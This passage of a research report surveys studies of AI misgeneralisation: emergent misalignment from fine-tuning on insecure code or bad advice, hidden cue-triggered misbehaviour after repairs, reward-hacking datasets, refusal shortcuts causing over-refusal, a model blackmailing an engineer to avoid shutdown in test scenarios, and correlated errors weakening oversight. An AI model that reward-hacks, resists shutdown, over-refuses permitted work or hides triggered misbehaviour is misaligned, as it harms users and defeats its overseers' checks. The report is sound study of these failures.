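The effect isn't specific to code either. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) generated 6,000 questions in each of eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on either correct or incorrect answers. Every set of incorrect answers made the model misaligned, and none of the correct sets did. When asked for quick ways to get money, the model trained on bad car advice gave suggestions that included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtle errors had a slightly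 larger effect than cartoonish ones.

A version of GPT-4o without safety training showed much the same effect, so the cause isn't just a loss of safety training. But the wrong answers used for fine-tuning were all written by a language model. When Wang and colleagues used natural, human-written data instead, broad misalignment appeared only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

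### Whether it counts as the same kind of failure

On coding requests, the fine-tuned model writes insecure code, as it was trained to. If the developers wanted secure code, the labels were wrong and the fault is misspecification. The change also spreads beyond coding, which the developers did not intend. This is underspecification, as with the grass detector, because the training set contains no questions about money or history and so fits both "write insecure code and otherwise behave as before" and "be malicious".

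Unlike the grass detector, which never learned to recognise cows on sand, GPT-4o already gave good answers to everyday questions before it was fine-tuned on bad code. Fine-tuning disrupted behaviour that earlier training had established. Those earlier answers also make it easy to show that the model is capable of the intended behaviour, as Shah and colleagues' definition requires. In Wang and colleagues' tests, about 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress the misalignment completely.

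The definition fits less well in another respect, because it requires the model to perform some other task well. The obvious candidate is "give malicious answers", but that rule predicts only about a fifth of the answers to ordinary questions and about two thirds of the answers to questions that look like coding tasks. The fine-tuned GPT-4o has acquired a tendency that depends heavily on context rather than a rule it follows consistently. Although agreeing with a user's incorrect sum is much less alarming than praising Nazis, the sycophantic models are a clearer case of goal misgeneralisation.

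### A change of character

The most popular explanation is that fine-tuning changes the character the model plays. Owain Evans, an alignment researcher who took part in the original experiment, argues from simplicity in an interview with Qureshi (2026). He says that an assistant that secretly plants flaws in Python code but is otherwise honest and helpful would have a very odd personality, and that pre-training text contains few like it. A generally malicious character is more familiar. This is the earlier argument about prior odds, applied to characters instead of rules. Evans adds that nobody has a full explanation, since networks can also learn very specific habits.

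Wang and colleagues looked for such a character inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature has a direction v in the space of possible activity. Out of 2.1 million features, they selected the 1,000 that had become most active in the misaligned models and tested each by steering, which means adding a multiple of its direction to the model's activity h:

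h′ = h + c·v

They kept the ten features with the strongest effects. Steering with a positive c made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and steering with a negative c made the misaligned versions behave better. The most effective feature, which they call "toxic persona", was active in every emergently misaligned model they examined. Steering shows that this feature can cause misalignment, but not why fine-tuning on bad car advice activates it.

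Another experiment makes the idea of a character more convincing, because its training examples contained no bad behaviour. Evans and colleagues trained a model on 90 harmless biographical answers, such as a favourite composer, that together matched Adolf Hitler. According to Qureshi, the model then identified as Hitler and expressed his political views, although the researchers had kept politics out of the data. Dubiński and colleagues report that 31% of the answers contained the name "Hitler" when the question used the same format as the training examples.

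### A by-product of how people chose the data

Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, treat emergent misalignment as a form of shortcut learning. Whoever puts a dataset together has some intent, and that intent determines both the task T (writing vulnerable code) and a persona S that runs through all the examples (someone hiding what they are doing). Since T and S always occur together in the data, training can't separate them. Their formula for the fine-tuned model's answer y to a prompt x is

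P(y | x) = Σ_p P(y | x, p) · P(p | x),

where the sum runs over the personas p that the model could adopt. Before fine-tuning, P(p | x) depends sensibly on the prompt, so that a child's question brings out a teacher's voice. Fine-tuning shifts the probability towards S for every prompt, including those on subjects the data never touched.

This account covers faults unrelated to malice. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a model on right-leaning financial advice from Reddit, and its answers on unrelated political topics also moved to the right.

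### Distance from the training data

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, doubt that the model adopts a new character everywhere. They propose that misalignment spreads to prompts in proportion to how closely they resemble the training data, and they measure resemblance in the original model, before any fine-tuning. If h(x) is the model's internal activity on prompt x, and μ is the average activity over the training prompts, the distance is

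d(x) = 1 − cos(h(x), μ).

Researchers fine-tuned six models on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sports advice, in twelve combinations of model and dataset. They then tested the models on 822 real user prompts that could be answered harmfully, and another language model rated each answer from 0 (benign) to 100 (evil). Answers to more distant prompts tended to get lower ratings, with an average rank correlation of −0.73, compared with −0.07 for the same models before fine-tuning.

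The correlation is impressive but slightly overstates the relationship. It uses averages over groups of up to twenty prompts, which smooth out most of the variation between individual prompts, and it comes from the network layer that gave the best result, though many other layers gave similar ones. The ratings are also noisy. On 200 answers, the correlation between the rating model and human judgement was 0.60, and agreement with two other language models was about the same. For the three advice datasets, more open-ended prompts also tended to lie closer to the training data, so distance may partly measure how open-ended a prompt is. The insecure code dataset showed no strong link of that kind.

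Li and colleagues then changed the format of the data. For example, they rewrote bad medical advice as Python functions and insecure code as conversational advice about programming. The code versions caused less misalignment than the advice versions, which look more like the test questions, and the change of format lowered the rate by 52.5% on average. The researchers tried to keep the content the same, but this is difficult. In one of their examples, the assistant in the conversational version defends the security flaw and dismisses the fix as fussy, while the code version only contains the flaw.

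Adding a few random tokens to the end of a question hardly changes its meaning, but it changed the average rating a lot, with a spread of 51 to 74 points depending on the model. Distance had almost no correlation with these changes. A direction that Li and colleagues fitted to the ratings predicted the changes better, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.75.

### Where the explanations disagree

If one shared persona drives emergent misalignment, the direction that represents it in one misaligned model should help repair another. Wang and colleagues found that their ten features worked across the models they had trained. Li and colleagues found an exception in Olmo, an open model. After Olmo was fine-tuned on bad medical advice, 4.48% of its answers were misaligned. Removing a misalignment direction computed from that model reduced this to 1.30%, but removing one computed from a copy fine-tuned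 on insecure code raised it to 15.28%. The two teams used different models and found their directions in different ways, so both may be right about their own cases. Still, the exception makes it risky to assume that a repair for one dataset will work for the next.

Only the account based on the curator's intent predicts that identical answers should have different effects when the reason for giving them changes. The teaching control supports this prediction. Distance can't explain the control's result, because the training prompts were still about code, and it can't explain why secure code is harmless. It does predict where misalignment will appear once training has produced it. But the control also creates a difficulty for Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, who trace the persona to the way the answers were generated. The assistant's answers were the same as in the original data, so the malice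 must come from giving insecure code to someone who didn't ask for it, not from the code itself.

The distance account predicts that the spread will be uneven, and there is strong evidence that it is. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues describe a shift on every prompt, which fits poorly with the rate rising from 20% to 65% when the question starts to look like code. Fine-tuning on bad examples also evidently differs from instructing a model to be evil. Li and colleagues compared the two and found that the instructed models were more evil on average (50 points against 28), but their ratings had no steady relation to distance, with correlations ranging from −0.66 to +0.69.

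These explanations can be combined. What the examples imply about the assistant may determine which behaviour spreads, and how closely a new input resembles the examples may determine how far. A good test would train models on harmful answers in several formats, with and without an innocent reason for the answers, and measure both effects in the same models.

### Learning to cheat from examples

Supervised training can also teach a model to cheat. School of Reward Hacks, a dataset that Taylor and colleagues released in 2025, contains low-stakes examples of reward hacking. Africa and Mani, who used about a thousand of these examples, list five of the assistant's tricks: writing code that works only on the known test cases, exploiting leaked instructions, gaming requirements about wording, picking the most lenient grader, and writing itself a generous reward function.

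This training involves no reward. The model only imitates, so it learns about scores only from the text of the examples. After this training, one model with 8 billion parameters cheated on about 76% of test tasks. Dubiński and colleagues count Taylor and colleagues' work among the demonstrations of emergent misalignment because the models also misbehaved outside the tasks they had learned to cheat on. Reinforcement learning that rewards bad answers can have the same effect. As with insecure code, the cheating is misspecification, because the examples demonstrated it, and only the wider misbehaviour is a failure of generalisation.

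### Repairs that leave a trigger behind

The simplest remedy is to add good examples, either mixed with the bad ones or after them. Dubiński and colleagues tested GPT-4o after each treatment, using both ordinary questions and questions that contained a cue from the bad data. In one experiment, they trained the model on thousands of recipes, where those for fish or seafood contained a poisonous ingredient, and the cue was any mention of fish or the sea. In the others, the cue was an instruction to format the answer as Python code.

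| Training data | Misaligned answers, ordinary questions | Misaligned answers, with the cue |
|---|---|---|
| 20% poisoned fish recipes, 80% normal recipes | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three questions |
| 20% insecure code, 80% good conversations | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 good conversations | near 0% | 0.41% |

When asked how to make a quick buck, the recipe model gave sensible suggestions. When the question mentioned the maritime industry, some of its answers were misaligned, including one that Evans describes as advice to steal cargo from ships. All the poisonous recipes in the training data involved fish and none of the good ones did, so the model learned from the good recipes when to behave badly as well as when to behave well. Training on good conversations afterwards worked much better than mixing good examples in with the bad ones, although it took many more examples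 than the 200 that had seemed sufficient in Wang and colleagues' tests.

Another treatment is inoculation prompting, in which developers add an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour look expected. This is meant to make the model less likely to take on a different character. Dubiński and colleagues tried this on the Hitler data with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without any instruction at test time, seven of ten models called themselves Hitler in at most 1% of their answers. With the training instruction, the rate was close to 100%. Even with the opposite instruction, never to adopt an unexpected character, models called themselves Hitler in a substantial share of answers, though this varied greatly between training runs. After training with a differently worded inoculation, a much narrower range of prompts triggered the behaviour.

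Two changes to the training answers reduced, but did not eliminate, misaligned answers under the inoculation prompt. After training on deliberately wrong trivia answers, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers under that prompt 21.6% of the time if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them itself. For DeepSeek-V3.1, adding written reasoning to the training answers lowered the rate from 6.3% to 3.1%.

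These treatments reduce misalignment overall, so they may be worth using. Their main danger is that ordinary tests overstate how well they work. A developer who has the training data can at least look for its distinctive topics and formats and include them in the test questions, but someone who receives only the finished model would have to guess what they are.

### Blocking the unwanted direction during training

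Gilligan-Lee and colleagues try to stop the model from learning the persona at all. Their method, GRASP, relies on the persona being the same in every example while the task varies. Insecure code contains many kinds of flaw, which move the parameters in different directions during fine-tuning, but the hidden malice always moves them in the same direction. That shared direction should therefore dominate ΔW, the total change that fine-tuning makes to each weight matrix.

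The method fine-tunes the model once in the ordinary way and finds the strongest single component of ΔW, which has an output direction u and an input direction v. It then discards that model and trains again from the start. This time it removes the part of every gradient g that lies along the component:

g ← g − ⟨g, uvᵀ⟩ uvᵀ

Existing knowledge along that direction stays in place, and only new reliance on it is blocked. A theorem states when the component really is the persona. Let m be the strength of the part of the task that all examples share, a the average strength of the persona, and r the number of roughly equal directions that make up the task. With enough data, the match between the component and the persona (1 is perfect) is at least

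1 − 2m / (a√r).

If m is a fifth of a and r is 16, the match is at least 0.9. If the task is twice as strong as the persona, the bound drops to 0, so there is no guarantee of a match. For a simple, uniform task, the strongest component might be the task itself, and blocking it would then remove what the developers wanted.

In a coding model with 32 billion parameters, GRASP removed all the measured misalignment caused by training on insecure code and kept 98% of the improvement on the coding task. It reduced misalignment from bad medical advice about fivefold in a much smaller model, and it more than halved the political drift. The method needs no labels for the unwanted trait, which is useful when nobody knows what to look for, but a person still has to decide whether the component it finds is worth removing. These results are for questions unrelated to the training examples. Given Dubiński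 and colleagues' findings, it would be wise to test the corrected models with coding cues too.

### Refusing because of a word

Safety training can teach models a shortcut. The harmful requests that developers train models to refuse often contain words such as "exploit". In *DeShortcut-Align*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning models learned to base their refusals partly on such words and partly on the chat template, the fixed formatting that surrounds a user's message. As a result, the models refused harmless requests that contained a sensitive word, and they became less safe when someone removed the template from a harmful request.

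Liu and colleagues tracked one model through reinforcement learning and found signs that it relied on the template for roughly the first 40 steps and then increasingly on words. After about 100 steps, the reward was close to its maximum, so little training signal remained to correct the model. This order fits the theoretical result that networks learn simple features first.

Their remedy begins by measuring how much each word contributes to a refusal. They mask word i in a harmful request and calculate the average change in the log-probability of the tokens y₁, …, y_n of the refusal:

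score(i) = | (1/n) Σ [log P(y_t | request without word i) − log P(y_t | full request)] |

A language model then writes harmless requests that contain the highest-scoring words, and these are added to the training data with helpful answers, so that the words become less reliable signs that a request should be refused. For the template, a second calculation hides the formatting from the model and trains it to give the same safe answer. In models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, the combined method reduced unnecessary refusals by over 58% and reduced the loss of safety when the template is removed by up to 72%. The method works because people can tell that a question about defending against an exploit is harmless, but it covers only the cues that someone has found.

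### When a model trains on its own agreement

Many developers also use consistency training, which rewards a model for giving consistent answers across several attempts at a question or versions of it. This training needs few or no human labels. In one version, the model writes three answers and trains on the one it assigns the highest probability. In another, it trains on its own revision of a draft. Consistency training can remove scattered errors, but it might strengthen systematic errors because they are already consistent.

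Africa and Mani tested seven consistency training methods on open models that they had first given one of four faults. The training reduced emergent misalignment in 72% of runs and reward hacking in 63%. It reduced sycophancy in only 25% of runs and usually made it worse. Most of the harm occurred in models that had not yet learned to follow instructions, where sycophancy rose by about 20 percentage points. In instruction-tuned versions of the same models, sycophancy hardly changed.

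The fourth fault was an ordinary shortcut. The models had learned to rate restaurant reviews from examples in which every review that mentioned the ambiance was positive and every other review was negative. The test reviews reversed this pattern. Consistency training reduced reliance on the shortcut in 50% of runs, the rate expected by chance. This result doesn't fit well with the idea that stable faults get stronger, since the rule about ambiance is as stable as sycophancy. Perhaps a model that follows the rule on nearly every attempt has almost no disagreement among its answers for the training to remove.

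Africa and Mani analysed the mechanism using η(s), the probability that an answer is misaligned given that the method scores it at s. Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers makes misalignment more likely if η rises with s, and less likely if it falls. In practice η barely changed with s, so the choice between answers could not explain most of the effects. Training on a single unselected answer per question reduced reward hacking and emergent misalignment about as reliably as training on selected answers. It did not increase sycophancy, whereas training on revised drafts raised it by 7.8 points. Retraining a model on its own output therefore seems to weaken its less stable faults, while selection and revision seem to favour sycophancy.

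Two of the seven methods produced far larger improvements, cutting reward hacking by about 50 points and emergent misalignment by 17. But the resulting models scored only 26% and 28% on a four-option multiple-choice test of general knowledge, where guessing gives 25%. Models treated with the other methods scored around 52%. A model that has lost most of its knowledge may cheat less because it can do less, so those gains look more like a loss of capability than a fix for the misbehavior.

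### Examples that include reasons

The insecure-code experiments suggest that a model learns both an answer and something about why it was given. Anthropic has tried to make use of this. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4, which sometimes behaved badly in fictional scenarios designed to tempt it, such as one where it could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Averaged over three kinds of scenario, it behaved badly 22% of the time.

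Kutasov and colleagues first trained the model on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant declined to misbehave, which lowered the rate only to 15%. They then generated new responses in which the assistant also discussed its values and obligations, and the rate fell to about 3%. The assistant acted correctly in both datasets, and both fit the rule "decline in stories like this one", but the second gives the model more information about the principle its developers intended.

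In a third dataset, which resembled the test much less, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice. Training on 3 million tokens of this text lowered the rate to about 1%, while reaching that rate with tempting scenarios had taken roughly 85 million tokens. The advice also led to better results on a broader set of alignment tests. The model had rewritten each response in the dataset to follow Anthropic's written principles for Claude more closely, and without that step the rate was 19%. Rewriting could improve the advice in many ways, so the experiment doesn't prove that the reasons alone made the difference.

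Training on scenarios close to the test generalized poorly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained this way, had a blackmail rate near zero, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was trained with the newer methods. A developer who tested only the blackmail scenarios would have thought the problem was solved. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their own tests also cover a limited set of situations, and that they don't fully understand why some of their methods work.

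## Measuring whether errors are consistent

A language model generates text partly at random, so it can answer the same question differently on each attempt. The version of GPT-4o that Betley and colleagues fine-tuned on insecure code gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions about a fifth of the time, and repeating a question would usually have produced a harmless one. Hägele and colleagues propose classifying failures by this variation. They interpret errors that recur on every attempt as consistent pursuit of the wrong outcome, and errors that appear on only some attempts as incoherence.

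The idea that more intelligent entities behave less coherently goes back to Sohl-Dickstein (2023), who also worked on the later paper by Hägele and colleagues. In a small survey, five people ranked 60 animals, famous humans, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. Entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. A survey of opinions can't show how AI systems fail, so Hägele and colleagues measured the systems' errors directly.

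### Bias, variance and error-incoherence

Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice question many times. Write each answer as a list f, with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others, and write the correct answer y in the same way. Let f̂ be the average of the model's answers. The average squared error then splits into two parts:

E‖y − f‖² = ‖y − f̂‖² + E‖f − f̂‖²

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance from the average answer to the correct one, and variance is how much the individual answers differ from their average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance, over a whole set of questions:

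error-incoherence = Σ variance / Σ error

It is 0 if the model never departs from its average behaviour, and 1 if all of its error is variance.

Suppose a question has options A, B and C, and A is correct. A model that answers A 10% of the time, B 80% and C 10% has an average answer of (0.1, 0.8, 0.1). Its squared bias is 0.9² + 0.8² + 0.1² = 1.46, and its variance is 1 − (0.1² + 0.8² + 0.1²) = 0.34. The table compares this model with three others.

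| How often the model answers A / B / C | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% / 80% / 10% | 1.46 | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| One third each | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0% / 100% / 0% | 2.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% / 10% / 0% | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.90 |

Guessing at random scores only 0.5, because the average of many random guesses is still far from the correct answer. The model in the last row always answers B when it is wrong, but 90% of its error counts as variance. When a model's wrong answers to a question are all the same, its error-incoherence on that question equals the share of attempts it gets right.

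If we score each of an emergently misaligned model's answers as aligned or misaligned, and a fifth of the answers to every question are misaligned, error-incoherence is 0.8. Yet Wang and colleagues found an internal "toxic persona" feature that was active in every emergently misaligned model they examined. A stable tendency can therefore produce mostly "incoherent" errors if it affects only some of the answers.

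### Longer reasoning and less consistent errors

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 models. The tasks included GPQA (difficult science questions), MMLU (general knowledge), SWE-bench (repairing real software) and questions such as whether the model would object to being disconnected. They collected at least 30 answers to each question. For GPQA and MMLU, they used ten sets of sample questions in the prompt and three attempts with each, so some of the variance comes from changes to the prompt. Their main results for multiple-choice questions use a cross-entropy version of the decomposition, but squared error gave similar trends.

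On SWE-bench, each attempt scores 1 or 0 on each of a task's unit tests, which check whether the code works. A task's error-incoherence is the chance that, for a randomly chosen failure, another attempt would pass the same test. It therefore shows how much trying again might help.

Across these tasks, errors were generally less consistent on questions where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Longer reasoning usually went with harder questions, so Hägele and colleagues also divided the attempts at each question into a longer and a shorter half. The longer attempts had higher error-incoherence, although accuracy was about the same in both halves. Difficulty alone therefore can't explain the pattern. But the comparison doesn't show that longer reasoning causes inconsistency. A model may reason for longer because it is already undecided, and a long argument can make more options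 look plausible than a short one can. When the researchers raised the models' reasoning budgets, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

A commenter on the forum essay *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* called the main result trivial because everyone makes more mistakes on harder tasks, but more mistakes don't have to mean that variance makes up a larger share of the error. A unit test that the model fails on every attempt adds to the error but not to the variance. Models could have given the same wrong answer to a hard question every time, but in the data they did so less than one might have expected.

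Averaging several answers made errors more consistent. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged up to 32 at a time. Variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, while bias stayed the same. They point out that averaging is often impractical for an agent that can't undo its actions. A fall in error-incoherence also doesn't mean that the errors serve a purpose. Averaging ten random guesses at the three-option question would reduce error-incoherence from 0.5 to 0.09, but the average would still contain no information about the answer.

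### Larger and newer models

Model size had a mixed effect on consistency. Larger Qwen3 models, up to 32 billion parameters, were more accurate on every group of MMLU questions. Their errors were more consistent on easy questions and tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern, but larger Llama 3 models were not less consistent on the hardest questions. Reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than model size did.

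Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, found that a larger share of errors on short factual questions were consistent in larger models. For each question a model got wrong, they drew 15 more answers and checked whether all of them meant the same as the original. In nine Qwen and Llama models, errors that varied became much rarer with size, while errors that never varied stayed about as common or rose slightly. This agrees with what Hägele and colleagues found for easy questions. Unvarying errors are a problem for a popular error-detection method, which looks for disagreement between a model's answers. On these errors, the method had an AUC of 0.36 to 0.54, where guessing gives 0.5.

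Hägele and colleagues also trained small transformers, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a function:

f(x) = ½ (x − b)ᵀ A (x − b)

Larger models ended closer to the lowest point, x = b, and their bias fell much faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the models learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

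Unlike the other experiments, this one measures variance between runs from 4,096 different starting points. The models always chose their most probable output, so repeated runs from one starting point would have been identical. If the starting points lay evenly around b, a model that never moved would have no bias, because its final positions would average to b. The critical essay adds that the small models' bias came from a lack of ability, and so is poor evidence about whether a much more capable system would pursue a wrong goal.

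All the frontier models in these experiments date from 2025. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) has newer figures on how much coding agents' scores vary when they repeat a task. The average standard deviation within a task was 7.3 points for GPT-6 Astra, 13.6 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 16.9 for Claude Fable 5.1. Astra got full marks on all five runs for 15 tasks and Opus for 9, but Opus got full marks at least once on 47 tasks and Astra on 36. Fable's total score varied the least of any model's from run to run, because its variations on individual tasks cancelled out.

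Error-incoherence also depends on how far the average score falls short of full marks, so these figures alone don't determine it. On a task with an average score of 60 out of 100, the squared bias would be 40² = 1,600. A standard deviation of 16.9 would give an error-incoherence of about 0.15, and one of 7.3 would give about 0.03. On a task with an average of 90, the same standard deviations would give about 0.74 and 0.35. So the newer results confirm that leading models still vary a lot between attempts, but they don't show whether variance's share of the error has risen or fallen since 2025.

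An agent can also reach the same result in different ways. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) therefore measures the consistency of an agent's outcomes separately from that of its actions and costs. An agent that fails a task every time, but through different actions each time, would have no error-incoherence under a measure based only on outcomes.

### Objections to the word "incoherence"

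*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* mainly criticizes the "Hot Mess" paper for giving "incoherence" a technical meaning and then drawing conclusions that depend on the ordinary one. The paper's team accepted part of this in a reply and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The paper now uses "error-incoherence", and in their revised summary Hägele and colleagues call its relationship with model intelligence "inconsistent". They still regard the results as a piece of evidence that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the coherent pursuit of goals nobody trained for.

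The essay also points out that a ratio doesn't measure the size of the error. A model with a tiny bias and a slightly larger variance would count as highly incoherent even if it hardly ever failed. A broken model that gives the same answer to everything would count as perfectly coherent. One commenter replies that the paper is about highly capable models, which nobody expects to be broken in this way. That is fair, but the example still shows that a low incoherence score doesn't establish that a model is pursuing a goal.

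Another commenter notes that varying one's behaviour is sometimes the best policy. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who picks randomly among the three moves with equal probability can't be exploited, but a measure that treats one move as correct would give this player an error-incoherence of 0.5, the same as someone guessing at the three-option question. The essay's author also worries about a model that behaves well during testing and pursues its own goal later. Its test results would not reveal that goal, regardless of what share of its remaining errors came from variance.

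The best defence of the interpretation comes from the same discussion. A model with strong general skills and a settled wrong goal would normally identify the action that best served that goal and take it every time, much as Langosco and colleagues' agent kept running past the coin. Errors that vary between attempts are therefore evidence against that kind of failure. This seems right, but the evidence is weak. It counts against a goal that controls every attempt, but much less against a tendency that appears in some attempts, as in emergent misalignment.

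Bias is also weak evidence of a wrong goal. A model that always names Sydney as the capital of Australia has an error-incoherence of 0 on that question, and the obvious explanation is a false belief. (Hägele and colleagues do distinguish bias that comes from the training objective from bias that comes from the model's departure from it.) To count the error as misalignment under Shah and colleagues' definition, we would also need to know that the model was capable of answering correctly.

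### One question many times, or one rule across many questions

The larger problem for this report is that error-incoherence compares a model's answers to the same question, while a systematic error, as the term has been used so far, is a pattern across different questions. An ordinary image classifier always gives the same photograph the same answer, so all of its error counts as bias, whether its mistakes are scattered or follow the grass rule.

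We can separate these two cases by stating the suspected rule first and then comparing error rates on two kinds of unfamiliar photographs. The rule gives the wrong answer on the first kind, such as cows on sand and empty meadows, and the right answer on the second, such as cows on grass at night and empty streets at night. The table uses equal numbers of each kind and adds two imaginary detectors that answer partly at random.

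| Detector | Error-incoherence | Errors where the grass rule is wrong | Errors where the grass rule is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the grass rule | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| Scattered mistakes, the same on every attempt | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Guesses afresh on every attempt | 0.50 | 50% | 50% |
| Follows the grass rule on 80% of attempts, does the opposite on the rest | 0.32 | 80% | 20% |

Error-incoherence is the same for the first two detectors, although one follows a shortcut and the other has broken down. The difference between the two error rates is 100 percentage points for the first and zero for the second. This difference is also large for the last detector, which follows the grass rule imperfectly, but that detector's error-incoherence is closer to that of the detector that guesses.

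We need to compare the two rates because there are only two possible labels. For a cow on sand, the only wrong answer is "no cow", which is also what the grass rule predicts, so even random guesses would seem to follow the rule whenever they were wrong.

Both kinds of repetition are useful for a language model. To test the models that Africa and Mani trained to agree with users, a researcher could pose a few hundred sums, half with a correct suggestion from the user and half with a wrong one, and ask each several times. Comparing the two halves would show whether the model follows the rule "confirm the user's answer". Comparing attempts at the same sum would show how reliably it does so, and would also indicate whether a majority vote could help. If a model agreed with a wrong suggestion 80% of the time, a vote would usually increase the error rate.

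### Retraining the model instead

Statisticians traditionally use this decomposition by keeping the input fixed and retraining the model. Bias is then the error of the average prediction across many trained copies, and variance is how much the copies' predictions differ. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2020) applied this to image classifiers in *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks*. They split 50,000 small photographs in half at random, trained a network on each half, and repeated this with three different splits. Both bias and variance were higher on test photographs with added noise, blur or bad weather than on clean ones, but most of the extra error was bias.

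This version can distinguish the first two detectors in the table. Copies trained on the same kind of farm photographs would probably all learn the grass rule and fail on the same pictures, which would count as bias. If the other detector's scattered mistakes depended on the random seed or the particular sample of training data, they would fall on different pictures in each copy and count largely as variance. Retraining therefore tests whether a failure comes from something the training runs share.

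The bias-variance decomposition doesn't show whether the failure follows an unintended rule. Suppose every copy of a network gave each of ten classes a probability of 10% whenever a picture was blurred. The squared bias would be 0.9² + 9 × 0.1² = 0.90 and the variance would be zero, even though the networks had stopped distinguishing between the classes. Kang and colleagues found that networks do drift towards constant answers like this on very unfamiliar inputs. Blur can also destroy detail that any classifier would need, so the copies may fail in the same way without relying on a shortcut.

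Retraining a large language model many times would be far too expensive, but comparing different models is a cheaper substitute. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) proposes a method for language models that rate transcripts. The method squares the difference between each rating and the intended measure, then estimates how much of the variation in these squared errors comes from the model, the prompt, the item being rated, the transcript and their combinations. This can distinguish a problem that a better prompt would fix from one that persists across models.

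### Errors that different models share

Separate models make the same mistakes more often than they would by chance. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time for random choices. In a second collection, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more. More accurate models also agreed more, even after the researchers accounted for company and architecture.

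Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that corrects for the agreement one would expect from accuracy alone:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is how often two models agree, and c_exp is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. For example, two independent models that each get 70% of four-option questions right would agree on 0.7² + 0.3²/3 = 52% of them. If they actually agree on 76%, κ is 0.24/0.48 = 0.5. The full measure uses the probabilities the models give to each option. Among 130 models, those with higher accuracy had more similar errors, even when Goel and colleagues compared only models from different developers.

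Models that make the same errors are less reliable for checking one another. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrated models less accurate than itself, partly because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. Goel and colleagues found that in weak-to-strong training, the strong model improved less when its errors were already similar to those of its weak supervisor.

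Capable models may share errors for simpler reasons than convergence on a common unintended target. Many questions have one wrong option that is much more tempting than the others, so two models could choose it for unrelated reasons. The baseline of one third doesn't account for this. Models also learn from much of the same text, including its mistakes, and developers sometimes train one model on another's output. If the answer key is wrong, accurate models will agree on a correct answer that the test counts as an error, and they will do so more often as they improve. Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, so difficulty is probably not the main reason for the trend, but that result doesn't rule out the other explanations.

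The measured overlap also depends on which questions are counted and how the models answer them. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions to which Qwen2.5-14B gave the same wrong answer every time. This is compatible with the 60% figure because Kim and colleagues counted only questions that both models got wrong and gave them a few options to choose from, while Tan and colleagues included questions that the larger model got right and let the models answer freely. A second model from another family can therefore catch many of the first one's consistent errors, even though the errors they share are far from random.

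A test for a common target needs a stated rule, just as a test of a single model does. Suppose the suspected rule is "choose the option that repeats the most words from the question". A researcher could rewrite the options so that a different wrong answer repeated the most words, without changing which answer was correct. If the models switched to that wrong answer, they would probably be following the same rule. If they still chose the original wrong answer, a shared misconception would be more likely.

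## How these errors relate to reward hacking

A rule stated in advance can show that a model's errors are systematic, but not what caused them. The feedback may have been misspecified, which a model can exploit by reward hacking, or it may have been correct but the model generalised badly from it. These causes are hard to tell apart when the feedback itself comes from a supervised model, as it often does when language models are trained.

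### Three objectives

Shah and colleagues locate the fault with a scheme they take from Ortega and colleagues, which distinguishes three objectives:

- the ideal objective is what the designers wish for;
- the design objective is what they actually use to build the system, such as a set of labels and a loss function;
- the revealed objective is whatever best describes what the system does.

Specification gaming, or reward hacking, occurs when the design objective departs from the ideal one. If the system instead competently does something other than what the design objective favours, the fault is goal misgeneralisation. Many researchers call the first gap outer misalignment and the second inner misalignment.

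Hägele and colleagues divide a model's bias in the same way:

bias = bias_spec + bias_mesa

Here bias_spec is how far the training objective departs from the intended one, and bias_mesa is how far the model's average behaviour departs from the training objective. Suppose an essay deserves 50 points, the labelling rule would give it 60, and a model trained on those labels gives it 65 on average. The total bias is 15 points, of which bias_spec is 10 and bias_mesa is 5. The two can also cancel out, as they would if the model gave the essay the correct 50 on average only because it had failed to learn the labels' error.

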